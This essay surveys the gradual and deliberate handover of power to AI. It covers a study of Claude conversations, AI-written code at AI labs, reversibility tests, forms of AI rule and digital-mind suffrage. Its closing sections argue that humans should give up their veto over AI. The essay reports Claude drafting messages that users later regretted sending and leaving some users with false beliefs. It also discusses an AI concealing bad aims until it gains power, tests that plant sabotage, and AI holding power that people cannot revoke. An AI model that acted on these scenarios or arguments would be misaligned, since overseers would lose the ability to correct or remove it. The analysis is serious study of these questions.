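In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were dating. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later returned to say they regretted sending a message and that "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had acted against their values, and in 0.048% they found signs that people had adopted a false belief. Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret, and people who still hold a false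 belief don't know that it is false.

The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users will complain about broken code, and emotional conversations will make up more of the sample.

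Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also liked conversations where they had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret. These ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a program that predicts which answers people will favour, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

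The study shows that some people willingly let an AI system judge for them and are pleased with the result. It doesn't compare this with what the same people would have done otherwise, such as asking a domineering friend or an astrologer. Its definition of situational disempowerment also leaves out most of what human primacy involves. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his values. By the same standard, a population could lose all influence over its government without being situationally disempowered.

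People's private habits with AI could have public consequences. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and their human members have stopped checking whether the results reflect what they care about, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values, even though people still approve it.

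### How far AI companies have automated their own work

AI companies publish unusually detailed figures on how much of their work they have handed to AI. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. The share has since reached 75%, with human developers reviewing the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Anthropic, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code before February 2025 and more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing puts the September figure above 90%.

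OpenAI uses a different measure. Fortune (2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

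Such numbers can mislead. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that an earlier prediction by Amodei about AI-written code had probably been false in a straightforward sense, although he seemed to claim it had come true. The newer figures are more official, but lines of code are a poor measure of work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

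People still decide what work to do, and the evidence on whether AI can do this better is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's answer 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time.

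At the same company, human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." To help study this problem, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and by taking away the hands-on practice that teaches researchers to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept.

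Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some of which track automation itself, such as the number of researchers and the share of spending that goes to computing power. Others relate more directly to control. Companies could record how researchers divide their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how many defects survive different levels of review, and which actions AI may take without approval. No single metric would be conclusive, but a rise in both defects and AI's role in high-stakes decisions would be a clear warning. Most of this information is not public, and Toner and colleagues call what companies release "patchy" and voluntary, so some proposals would require companies to report it.

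Even complete figures from AI companies would be weak evidence about whole societies. These companies know their own models well and can choose tasks that suit them. Failures in code also tend to show up quickly, whereas a court judgment or a school curriculum can be bad for years before anyone can prove it. Nor does the share of work AI does measure how much control it has. AI could write all of a company's code while people made every important decision, or it could do a twentieth of a government's work and decide who goes to prison. Neither these figures nor the conversations with Claude show whether people could take the work back.

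### Five tests of whether people could take control back

Soon after a handover, people may be able to reverse it with just an announcement. Later, they may have lost the necessary skills, come to depend on the system, or stopped understanding it. The law may also have changed, and AI systems or their owners may have gained enough power to refuse to give control back.

1. Could people do the work next month, and is anyone training their successors? When the United States set out to refurbish its W76 nuclear warheads in the 2000s, its weapons agency found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a classified material inside them. It had kept few records, and nearly everyone with the expertise had left. It did recover the method, at a cost of about a year and tens of millions of dollars. The best evidence for this test is a drill in which people actually run the service without AI.

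2. What would stop if the system were off for a week, and would rivals have to switch theirs off too? Lock-in often comes from sunk costs, routines and the need to fit in with everyone else, as Jedlička notes, and less often from better technology. His example is the British law of 1846 that settled a "gauge war" between railways with tracks of different widths. The Great Western Railway's broad track had allowed faster trains in official trials, but the company finally abandoned it in 1892 because the rest of the network used the narrower one. AI developers face a similar difficulty. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but says that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front.

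3. Can someone who does not rely on the system explain its decisions and catch its mistakes? If only a second AI system can check the first, people have to trust the second. Such checks can still be useful: Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. One can test human reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they find. Chan and colleagues propose a harsher version, in which an AI system has orders to sabotage the research and the company measures how often its safeguards notice.

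4. Who has the legal power to end the arrangement, and how many people must agree? A law that a simple majority can repeal is far easier to undo than a constitutional clause, a treaty, or property rights that AI systems hold in their own name. The United Kingdom could leave the European Union because the EU's treaties contained an exit procedure. It still took three and a half years from the referendum, and the government had to recruit trade negotiators because Brussels had handled that work for over four decades.

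5. Could the AI system, or whoever owns it, stop people from taking control back? This depends on whether it controls the money, the police, the communications network or the information on which people would base their decision. The EU could make Britain's departure expensive, but it had no army in London.

Failing one of the first four tests usually makes a reversal slow and costly, while failing the fifth can make it impossible, whatever the law says. In every case, it also matters how long the reversal takes. If it takes two years to train enough clerks to run a pension system, and pensioners need their money every month, people cannot switch the AI off until the clerks are ready. They would have to train them while the AI was still running the system, perhaps over its owner's objections.

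Anthropic's reliance on AI-written code looks fairly reversible for now. Most of its engineers wrote their own code until 2025 and could do so again, though one says they haven't written any for about five months. Many staff think Claude's code is now about as easy to understand and build on as a colleague's. Managers can change the policy whenever they like, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that Claude could stop them. The main obstacle is that the company would fall behind its competitors. After a few years of hiring people who have never programmed without AI, it could also lose the ability to go back, without anyone deciding that it should.

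### The missing steps in gradual scenarios

All five tests are about whether people could take control back. Jedlička thinks writers on gradual loss have neglected the separate question of whether people would try. His August 2026 paper criticises two accounts from 2025 for leaving out the steps in which people work out what is happening to them and organise a response. One is Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions will stop serving people they do not need, and the other is the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk.

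Kasirzadeh describes how many AI harms, each short of catastrophic, can together weaken a society until it can no longer recover and collapses. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which institutions might keep working very efficiently but no longer serve people.

Jedlička's main objection to Kasirzadeh is that, in her account, damage in one part of society spreads to the others, but nobody sees it and acts to reduce it. Her account also leaves out conflict between groups with opposing interests. He argues that how people react depends on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a sound bank, and a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could change policy long before it is true.

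Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička also faults them for treating the spread of AI as roughly uniform across the world. The European Union has stricter AI rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. He expects these places to follow different paths, so losing control in one would not necessarily mean losing it everywhere.

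Jedlička finds that both accounts also overlook how people feel about the machines. He expects some people to grow attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their living, and they may form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". Others will resent systems that tell them what to do, as people often do when they feel their freedom is threatened. He expects the two camps to fight over how far AI should spread.

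Defenders of Kasirzadeh could accept nearly all of this. Her scenario ends in collapse, and violent conflict over AI would be one more thing pushing society towards it. A harder objection is that visible harm often leads to repair. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects around 1960, many governments tightened their rules on new medicines. For accumulative risk to end in collapse, harms must build up faster than such repairs, or be too hard to trace to their cause.

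Kulveit and colleagues could answer differently, because their argument is about the direction of incentives and does not depend on a smooth decline. Differences between countries might even add to the pressure, since a cautious country could end up like the slower company in the growth example. But if a cautious country keeps enough people who can run a hospital or a tax office without AI, other countries could learn from them later, which is an advantage the slower company may lack.

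They could also question whether resistance would work. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and admits that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. His more encouraging example is the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI in film and television. But the studios gave way because they could not make new scripted shows without writers, and the same strike would achieve much less against a studio that could make shows without them.

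People may also not want to resist. Jedlička lists attachment among the things that could change the course of events, but it may make people more willing to hand over control. The high ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that some users enjoy having decisions made for them.

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, that some paths may end in the disempowerment they describe, and that people could lose control permanently even while living peacefully alongside AI. He gives no probabilities and no method for working out which path is likely. He also notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

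## The forms a peaceful handover could take

People who agreed to let AI govern would still have to settle the terms. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, a critic of the idea, finds it hard to discover what it would look like in practice (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). Critics often have the most extreme version in mind. Williams defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give ultimate control over its future to "some sort of all-powerful AI" (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026). That definition fits only the last of five forms that the essayist Scott Alexander named in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026).

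### What would change hands

An AI system could forecast rainfall and estimate costs for a city council deciding whether to build a reservoir, and the council could then vote. The legal scholar Mauro Zamboni separates these two jobs in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). He calls gathering, comparing and communicating knowledge an epistemic function, and says legislative judgment belongs to democratically authorised institutions.

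The council could also let the system make the choice. As with the parliament that delegated its budget, this becomes a handover only if people give up the right to reverse the system's choice, or let the system decide which of its choices they may reverse. A handover therefore transfers the power to overrule, and with it the power to change the rules about who decides.

According to preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, 88% of parliaments already use AI in some way, and some members and staff use tools that their parliament has not approved (Rey, *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, 2026). In November 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution, by 405 votes to 133, which accepts that AI can support lawmaking but opposes "purely automated political decisions" (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). This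 position is stricter than a ban on handover, because it would also rule out letting an AI system make decisions that a council could reverse.

Five questions help to compare proposals: which decisions the transfer covers, whether one AI or many decide, who authorises it, whether people can revoke it, and what people keep. The question of who authorises the transfer is awkward for any plan that affects the whole world. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. India has the world's largest electorate, with nearly 970 million registered voters in 2024, but even a unanimous referendum there would express the consent of fewer than one person in eight worldwide.

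### Scott Alexander's five forms

According to Michael Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026), Alexander uses "handoverists" for people who, unlike successionists, put human interests first. They think aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible. His five forms of handover are Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names refer to human institutions or ideas about government, which suggest how each form might work.

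An AI could leave ordinary politics to people and step in only if they crossed certain lines, for instance by abolishing elections. Turkey's army played a similar role. It regarded itself as the guardian of Kemalism, the secular and nationalist programme of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish Republic in 1923. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and both times it allowed elections again within about three years, after the country had adopted a new constitution. With an AI as guardian, citizens might notice no difference from democracy in a quiet decade. But this is a partial handover, because the AI would have the final say on whatever it protected. It would rarely need to use its veto, but the power would be real, unlike the British monarch's nominal veto.

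President Claude takes its name from Anthropic's AI model. If the office worked like an ordinary presidency, the AI would run the executive while people kept the legislature, the courts and the right to vote it out. That would be delegation, provided a human candidate could still win and do the job. The United States would first have to amend its constitution, which requires the president to be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35. An AI president would be harder to restrain than a human one. A new American president fills about 4,000 political posts with people who can object, resign or talk to the press. An AI could fill them all with copies of itself, and Congress would then have to uncover any abuse without help from insiders.

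A Parliament of Angels would presumably divide power among many well-meaning AI systems. The advantage of using many systems depends on how independent they are. Suppose five systems vote on questions with a right answer, and each is right 90% of the time. The majority is right about 99% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% of the time if all five are copies that make the same mistakes. The name doesn't indicate who would choose the members. The arrangement is a handover if members choose their own successors, but only delegation if citizens can replace them at elections.

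A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest of life alone. An AI version might prevent wars, engineered plagues and the building of dangerous rival AI systems, while people ran everything else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by an alignment researcher, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) along these lines and mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea in 2022.

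The watchman's role would be difficult to make revocable, even though it sounds modest. Anyone who wanted to build a forbidden weapon would have a reason to get the watchman dismissed first, so its designers would probably make dismissal very hard. It would also need enough surveillance to find a hidden laboratory and enough force to close one in any country. If the watchman alone interprets its mandate, including whether a vaccine laboratory counts as a weapons laboratory, it could end up governing much of biological research.

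In the God form, the AI's mandate has no limits. Once people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, Alexander suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit", as Teslo quotes him. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), another critical essay, quotes "universe" instead of "world", which would leave even less outside the AI's control. Teslo understands Alexander to prefer this form, and doubts that anyone could ever establish the AI's benevolence. The prompt doesn't say what life would be like afterwards. The AI might decide that people are happiest governing themselves and hand nearly everything back, but this would last only as long as it continued to think so.

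In the table, the entries for the first four forms are inferences from the human models, and an actual design could differ.

| Form | Decisions covered | One AI or many | Who authorises it | Can people revoke it? | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Breaches of a few protected principles | One guardian | Whoever writes the constitution | Not against the guardian's will | Ordinary politics |
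| President Claude | Running the executive | One, perhaps in many copies | Voters, after a change in the law | Yes, at elections or by impeachment | Legislature, courts and votes |
| Parliament of Angels | Making laws | Many | Voters or a founding assembly | Only if citizens can replace the members | Perhaps the choice of members |
| Night Watchman | Preventing violence and catastrophe | Probably one | In effect, the major powers or its builders | Probably very hard by design | Everything outside security |
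| God | Everything | One | Whoever judges it aligned and gives the prompt | Only if the AI agrees | Whatever the AI leaves to them |

An illustration in Parekh's essay places the five forms along a slider from human control today to God. A single scale is misleading because the forms differ in more than one way. Night Watchman comes after President Claude on the slider, although it covers fewer subjects. A voter who cares mostly about daily life might prefer the watchman, while one who cares mostly about being able to undo a mistake should prefer the president. People could also adopt one form as a step towards another. *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI safety researchers, describes a transition in more detail, and Teslo considers it the most concrete account of handover available.

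Later in the same series, Parekh (2026) lists five answers to the question of who decides: one AI, a few AI companies, one capital city, two capitals, or billions. Only the first is clearly a handover, though the next three would leave power with very few people. Parekh hopes for the last, with billions of AI systems working for 8 billion people. That would be delegation on an enormous scale if the systems answered to their users, but not if they could vote on their own behalf.

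### Votes for digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems that might have experiences and interests of their own. If a society came to believe that it had created some, it might give them political rights out of fairness, without intending to hand over control. If digital minds outnumbered humans, those rights could give them control anyway.

Suppose that all 8 billion people have a vote, children included, and that 72 billion digital minds have one too. The human share of the vote is

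$$\frac{8}{8+72} = 10\%.$$

The figure of 72 billion is hypothetical, but software can multiply quickly. In most countries it takes 18 years to raise a new human voter, and it might take a few minutes to copy a digital one if a computer is free to run it. If digital voters reached 8 billion, matching the number of human voters, and then doubled every year, the human share would fall from a half to a tenth in a little over three years. Whoever owned the computers could also stuff the ballot in a new way, by creating voters before an election.

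A tenth of the vote can still decide an election when the other voters are divided. If people all voted the same way, they could decide any two-way vote in which the larger group of digital minds had fewer than 40 billion votes, or about 56% of the digital total. But people rarely agree that completely. Billions of copies of one model might, and if digital minds voted as a bloc, the human vote would hardly matter.

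Existing voters have made themselves a minority before. In 1918 the British Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30 and nearly all men over 21, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to about 21 million. The country remained a democracy. However, the new voters were the existing voters' wives, sons and workmates, and they could not triple their own numbers by the next election.

People could take the vote back from digital minds only while humans had enough votes to repeal the law that granted it. If repeal needed a simple majority, 8 billion united human voters would lose that power once there were 8 billion digital voters. If it needed two-thirds, they would lose it once there were more than 4 billion. At 16 billion, digital minds would have two-thirds of the votes and could change the constitution without human support. So a constitutional guarantee that protects digital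 minds from a hostile majority also brings forward the date when humans can no longer reverse the decision. The handover would be complete on that date, though the law that caused it might have passed years earlier as an ordinary extension of the franchise.

One way to keep the human share of the vote from shrinking is to give digital votes less weight. With 72 billion digital voters, counting each digital vote as one-ninth of a human vote would give both groups half. But the fraction would have to shrink again after every round of copying, and it is hard to defend to someone who supports digital votes because all minds deserve equal respect. Another option is to give each family of copies one vote, which requires a rule for when a copy has changed enough to count as a new person.

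A third option is to require separate majorities among humans and digital minds. After independence in 1960, Cyprus required tax laws to win majorities among both Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot representatives. The Turkish Cypriot members used this rule in 1961 to block the renewal of taxes, and the power-sharing system collapsed amid violence at the end of 1963. With a similar rule, humans could block laws that digital minds wanted to impose on them, but they would need digital minds' support to pass their own.

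A society could also protect digital minds without giving them the vote. Children and foreign residents have legal protection against cruelty in most countries but usually cannot vote in national elections. This would prevent digital minds from outvoting humans, but it would also create a permanent, perhaps very large, class of residents without political power.

### Dividing up space

Humans and AI could also divide territory instead of votes. Humans would keep the solar system, and AI would direct the resources beyond it. This would leave people with more than they would get under the division of the Milky Way that Bales imagined.

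The human part would be enormous by present standards, because the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. But it would be a tiny share of the whole, since the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars. How much people would be giving up therefore depends on what they care about. Someone who wants safety, comfort and self-government for her descendants might lose nothing she would miss, but a person who thinks humanity should shape the long-run future would be giving away almost all of it.

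It isn't clear who could authorise the deal. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, so no government owns the distant stars or has an obvious right to give them away. Spain and Portugal made a similar bargain in 1494, drawing a line to divide lands outside Europe that they had mostly never seen, but England and France later ignored it.

If people kept the solar system and gave AI the space beyond it, revoking the grant would soon be impractical. An order to turn back would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun, and people would wait at least as long again to learn whether the AI had obeyed. By then it might control far more energy and industry than they did. People would keep the solar system only if the AI chose to respect the border or had good reasons to.

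The AI might also want guarantees, because people who governed the solar system with complete freedom could build a rival superintelligence and send it out to contest the rest. An AI that worried about this would want to inspect human laboratories. The division could then include a night watchman, and people would not have the final say on every question even at home.

### Representatives, central banks, regents and children

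People already live under many decisions they did not make, and a supporter of handover might say that AI rule is just one more case.

Electing representatives is the easiest form to classify. It is delegation, because voters regularly get the chance to dismiss their representatives, and new ones can repeal what the old ones did. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament owed them his judgement and should not simply obey their opinions. They could not overrule him between elections, but in 1780 he withdrew from the contest because he was heading for defeat. Electing AI representatives would also be delegation, as long as voters could find someone else to do the job and the AI had no control over the vote count.

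Independent central banks look more like a handover, because governments set them up so that voters cannot easily interfere. The British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, but it still sets the inflation target and can instruct the Bank in an extreme emergency, and Parliament can repeal the arrangement. The European Central Bank is much better protected, because its independence is written into treaties that all 27 member states would have to agree to change. This is close to a handover but still delegation, because the states could change the treaties if they wanted to badly enough, plenty of people outside the bank know how to run monetary policy, and the bank cannot force governments to leave it alone.

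A regent rules in place of a monarch who is too young or too ill. This is a temporary handover for a child monarch, who cannot dismiss the regent, but delegation for a parliament that can. Some people might accept AI rule on similar terms, until humanity is wise enough to govern itself again. Historically, regency has been a poor guarantee that power will be returned. Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became protector of the 12-year-old Edward V in the spring of 1483 and had taken the crown by the end of June. Even if an AI regent were honest, someone would have to judge when humanity was ready, because there is no known date for this as there is for a child's coming of age. The arrangement is a handover with no fixed end if the AI makes that judgment, but delegation if people can end it on a set date and have kept the skills and power to do so.

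The transfer of power between generations is the hardest comparison. Older people eventually give up the final say completely, nobody votes on it, and the dead cannot take it back. In these three ways, it is more drastic than a Night Watchman, yet few people regard it as a disaster. Some successionists want to treat AI as humanity's next generation. Teslo cites an essay by Ginevra Davis, who suggests that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose.

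Strictly, passing power to children is neither delegation nor a handover, since humans have the final say before and after it. That only settles the definition, and a successionist could fairly ask why the heirs' species should matter so much. Part of the answer is that human heirs do not stay a separate group from the people they govern. The young eventually take over from the old, so nearly everyone belongs to the generation in charge at some point. After a complete handover to AI, people would still be born, but none of them would ever belong to the group in charge.

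## Arguments for and against a deliberate handover

A utilitarian blogger writing as Bentham's Bulldog makes an unusually detailed case for a deliberate handover in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). He thinks people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI that weighs moral arguments and sometimes changes its priorities because of them, instead of copying whatever people value today. Someone who opposes a handover could still agree with him that, if one is coming, it should go to systems that think carefully about ethics.

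His argument has four main premises:

1. AI could become much wiser, more capable and faster than people at making important decisions.
2. If people stay in charge, they risk grave moral errors, above all towards digital minds.
3. Human values will drift far from today's whoever is in charge, so human rule would not preserve them.
4. In the long run AI will probably make most important decisions anyway, so the practical question is which AI and on what terms.

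He compares the change to electing representatives, but that comparison supports only an AI that voters can dismiss. He would like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. This would still be delegation as long as people could actually use the process. It is harder to decide whether people should ever accept a handover they cannot reverse.

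### What his estimates imply

Bentham's Bulldog sorts possible futures into three kinds by how well they use the resources that advanced technology will make available. An optimal world follows the correct values, a compromise world balances the moral views that reasonable people hold, and an unguided world, like the present one, isn't directed by any particular set of values. He guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world. He expects a well-executed handover to produce the optimal world if there are objective moral truths and the compromise world if there are none. He thinks human rule would leave the world unguided.

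On these guesses, an optimal world might score 100 and an unguided world 1. If a failed handover scored 0, a handover with a 2% chance of producing the optimal world would be a better bet than human rule. If failure could score -100, for instance because the AI filled space with suffering, the chance of success would have to be slightly above 50% for the handover to be the better bet.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend gambling at such odds and wants strong evidence first. On his numbers, a utilitarian also has good reason to be patient. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A century spent checking the AI would be a tiny loss by comparison, unless the delay prevented the handover altogether. Bentham's Bulldog worries about this and is wary of measures that would block a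 handover in the short term.

### Checking the six preconditions

He lists six conditions that AI should meet before people hand over most critical decisions. He suggests the checks in the table for alignment, philosophical aptitude and testing, and the others are natural ways to apply his conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How people might check |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No hidden scheming | Give the AI real chances to misbehave, or study its internal workings |
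| Philosophical aptitude | A genuine interest in moral truth and skill at finding it | Ask professional philosophers to compare it with the best humans, and design benchmarks |
| No lock-in | Willingness to revise its values | Present new arguments and evidence, and see whether it responds |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Ask the same questions in different words, months apart |
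| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions it receives | Compare its forecasts and plans with those of experts |
| Testing | A good record at low stakes, then a period of advising on high-stakes decisions | Let it run a company, then compare its advice with results |

People can measure an AI's ability, coherence and track record at least roughly. If an AI made 1,000 low-stakes decisions without a serious failure, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such decisions. A government that made 10,000 similar decisions a year might still see nearly 30 failures. The figure also doesn't apply to decisions unlike the ones in the test, and some of those, such as how to settle the galaxy, can't be tested in advance.

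Alignment is harder to check, because an AI with bad aims would have good reason to behave well until it held power. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only while they ran. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their emissions on the road. An AI that wanted power might behave differently only after the handover, when it would be too late to reject it. Better tools for reading an AI's motives from its internal workings could solve this, but people would have to rely on those tools for an irreversible decision.

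Bentham's Bulldog replies that the uncertainty will not last, because in 500 years people will either be dead or know whether they have solved alignment. If a superintelligence could seize power and didn't, that would be some evidence that its aims were good. But people would get this evidence only once the AI was already able to overpower them, and an AI that expected to receive power peacefully would have no need to seize it.

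Philosophical aptitude is hard to test for a different reason. A chess player can tell that an opponent is stronger by losing to her, but ethics has no comparable test. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, about a third favoured each of the three main families of ethical theory. If a panel this divided preferred an AI's arguments, that would show that the arguments were impressive, but not that their conclusions were true. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethical answers are harder to verify than those in many other fields. He thinks the problem is far from hopeless, and that even an upgraded Claude that had not solved ethics would be an improvement on human rulers.

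The conditions are also in tension with one another. People would examine the AI's values before the handover, but an AI that meets the no-lock-in condition may have quite different values 50 years later. They would therefore have to verify how it revises its values, which is harder than verifying the values it currently holds. The conditions also help only if someone applies them at the right time. Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual process to include distinct decisions, such as whether to give AI control of the legal system. People could still miss the right time, as the parliament that delegated its budget did.

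He responds more convincingly to the complaint that a handover is irrevocable, arguing that people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, so keeping power in human hands is not automatically the cautious choice. Still, people who keep power can hand it over later, but they can reverse a handover only if the AI agrees. His answer is most persuasive if human rule is likely to become permanent and bad, for example under a dictator with an automated police force.

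### Who would build the ruler

If an AI is going to govern, companies and governments will compete to set its goals. Bentham's Bulldog proposes two safeguards against this. An international project could build the AI under tight rules about who else may build one. Alternatively, governments could hand over decisions only when leading models from rival developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all agree on a plan, with human and AI investigators watching for collusion.

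The agreement rule leaves the decision to people whenever the models disagree, but it protects less well against errors the models share. Their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may agree for the same reason that five copies of one system would. The companies also share some interests, such as light taxes on computing. The international project avoids relying on rival companies, but any body strong enough to stop everyone else from building advanced AI would itself be worth capturing.

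Opponents of a handover also face the problem of entrenched power. If superintelligent AI obeys people, somebody has to give it orders, and a president with an obedient robot army might be harder to remove than any ruler today. An AI with firm principles could refuse an order to cancel an election, but it wouldn't need to govern to do so, just as a soldier can refuse an illegal order without becoming head of state.

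### Advice without the final say

People could get much of the benefit of a wise AI by asking for its advice and keeping the final say. Bentham's Bulldog wants a period of consultation, but doesn't think it should last. He compares human oversight of a superintelligence to letting a beginner veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, which would only make the play worse.

But everyone already knows that Carlsen plays well and wants to win, and people would be much less sure of the AI. Suppose that human vetoes would waste a tenth of the value a sound AI could produce, but would save half of that value if the AI were unsound and would otherwise lose all of it. The veto is then worth keeping unless people are more than about 83% sure that the AI is sound. If vetoes wasted only 1% of the value, that threshold would rise to about 98%.

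Bentham's Bulldog would put the waste far higher, because he expects people to ignore the advice that matters most. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. If an AI told people that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, he thinks most would not care. He also argues that people have already made the moral improvements they minded least, so an AI's most important corrections would probably be the ones they most disliked.

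People sometimes make moral changes at great cost. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it compensated the owners, but not the enslaved people, with £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The organised campaign against the slave trade had begun nearly half a century earlier, in 1787. Such slow progress is a serious problem if technology will fix the shape of the future within a few years, though less so if people can first slow the technology down.

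Bentham's Bulldog also cites speed as the reason human oversight could be dangerous in an emergency. But people can delegate urgent decisions without giving up slower ones. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit breakers that automatically halt trading when prices fall past limits officials set in advance. Very few decisions about the long-run future would have to be made within a second.

The behavior of current chatbots gives some support to the claim that AI will be more virtuous than people. Bentham's Bulldog finds them already nicer and more reflective than people, and suspects he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But a chatbot has nothing to gain from being cruel to its users, and its developer trains it to be agreeable. Patience with customers is weak evidence of how any person or AI would behave once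 nobody could remove them from power.

### The state as a service provider

In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander begins by treating the state as a service provider, whose tasks AI may be able to take over like those of any other provider. Most people don't care whether a human issues their passport, and if an AI could process pensions, plan roads and settle small lawsuits better than officials can, it would be odd to insist on officials for their own sake.

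Much of government is like this, which is a good argument for extensive automation. But states also decide which services to provide, who pays for them and when to use force. A citizen has to obey the law even if she voted against it, whereas a customer who dislikes her bank can switch to another. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, similarly separates whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work and analysis.

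Sandy Springs, Georgia, shows that a government can hand over most of its work and still control it. When the city was founded in 2005, it hired a private company to run nearly all its services except the police and fire departments. The elected council kept the power to decide what it wanted and whom to pay. In 2019 the city brought most of the work back in-house because it expected to save money. A city could hand nearly all its services to AI on similar terms and keep the final say, as long as it could still find people or another system to do the work instead.

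### Moral error and the number of digital minds

Bentham's Bulldog argues that nearly every past society did terrible things it thought acceptable, such as torturing prisoners or oppressing people because of their race or sex, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious error. He expects future societies to be most at risk of mistreating digital minds, because there could be so many of them and they could seem so unlike people.

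He cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns against taking the number literally. Let $N$ be this ratio, $c$ the probability that digital minds can have experiences, and $d$ the amount by which a handover raises each one's chance of decent treatment. The expected number of digital minds that benefit, for every human who loses political influence, is

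$$N \times c \times d.$$

If $c$ and $d$ are each one in a thousand, the result is $10^{15} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{9}$, or a billion digital minds per human. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that stakes of this size outweigh the harm of disenfranchising people.

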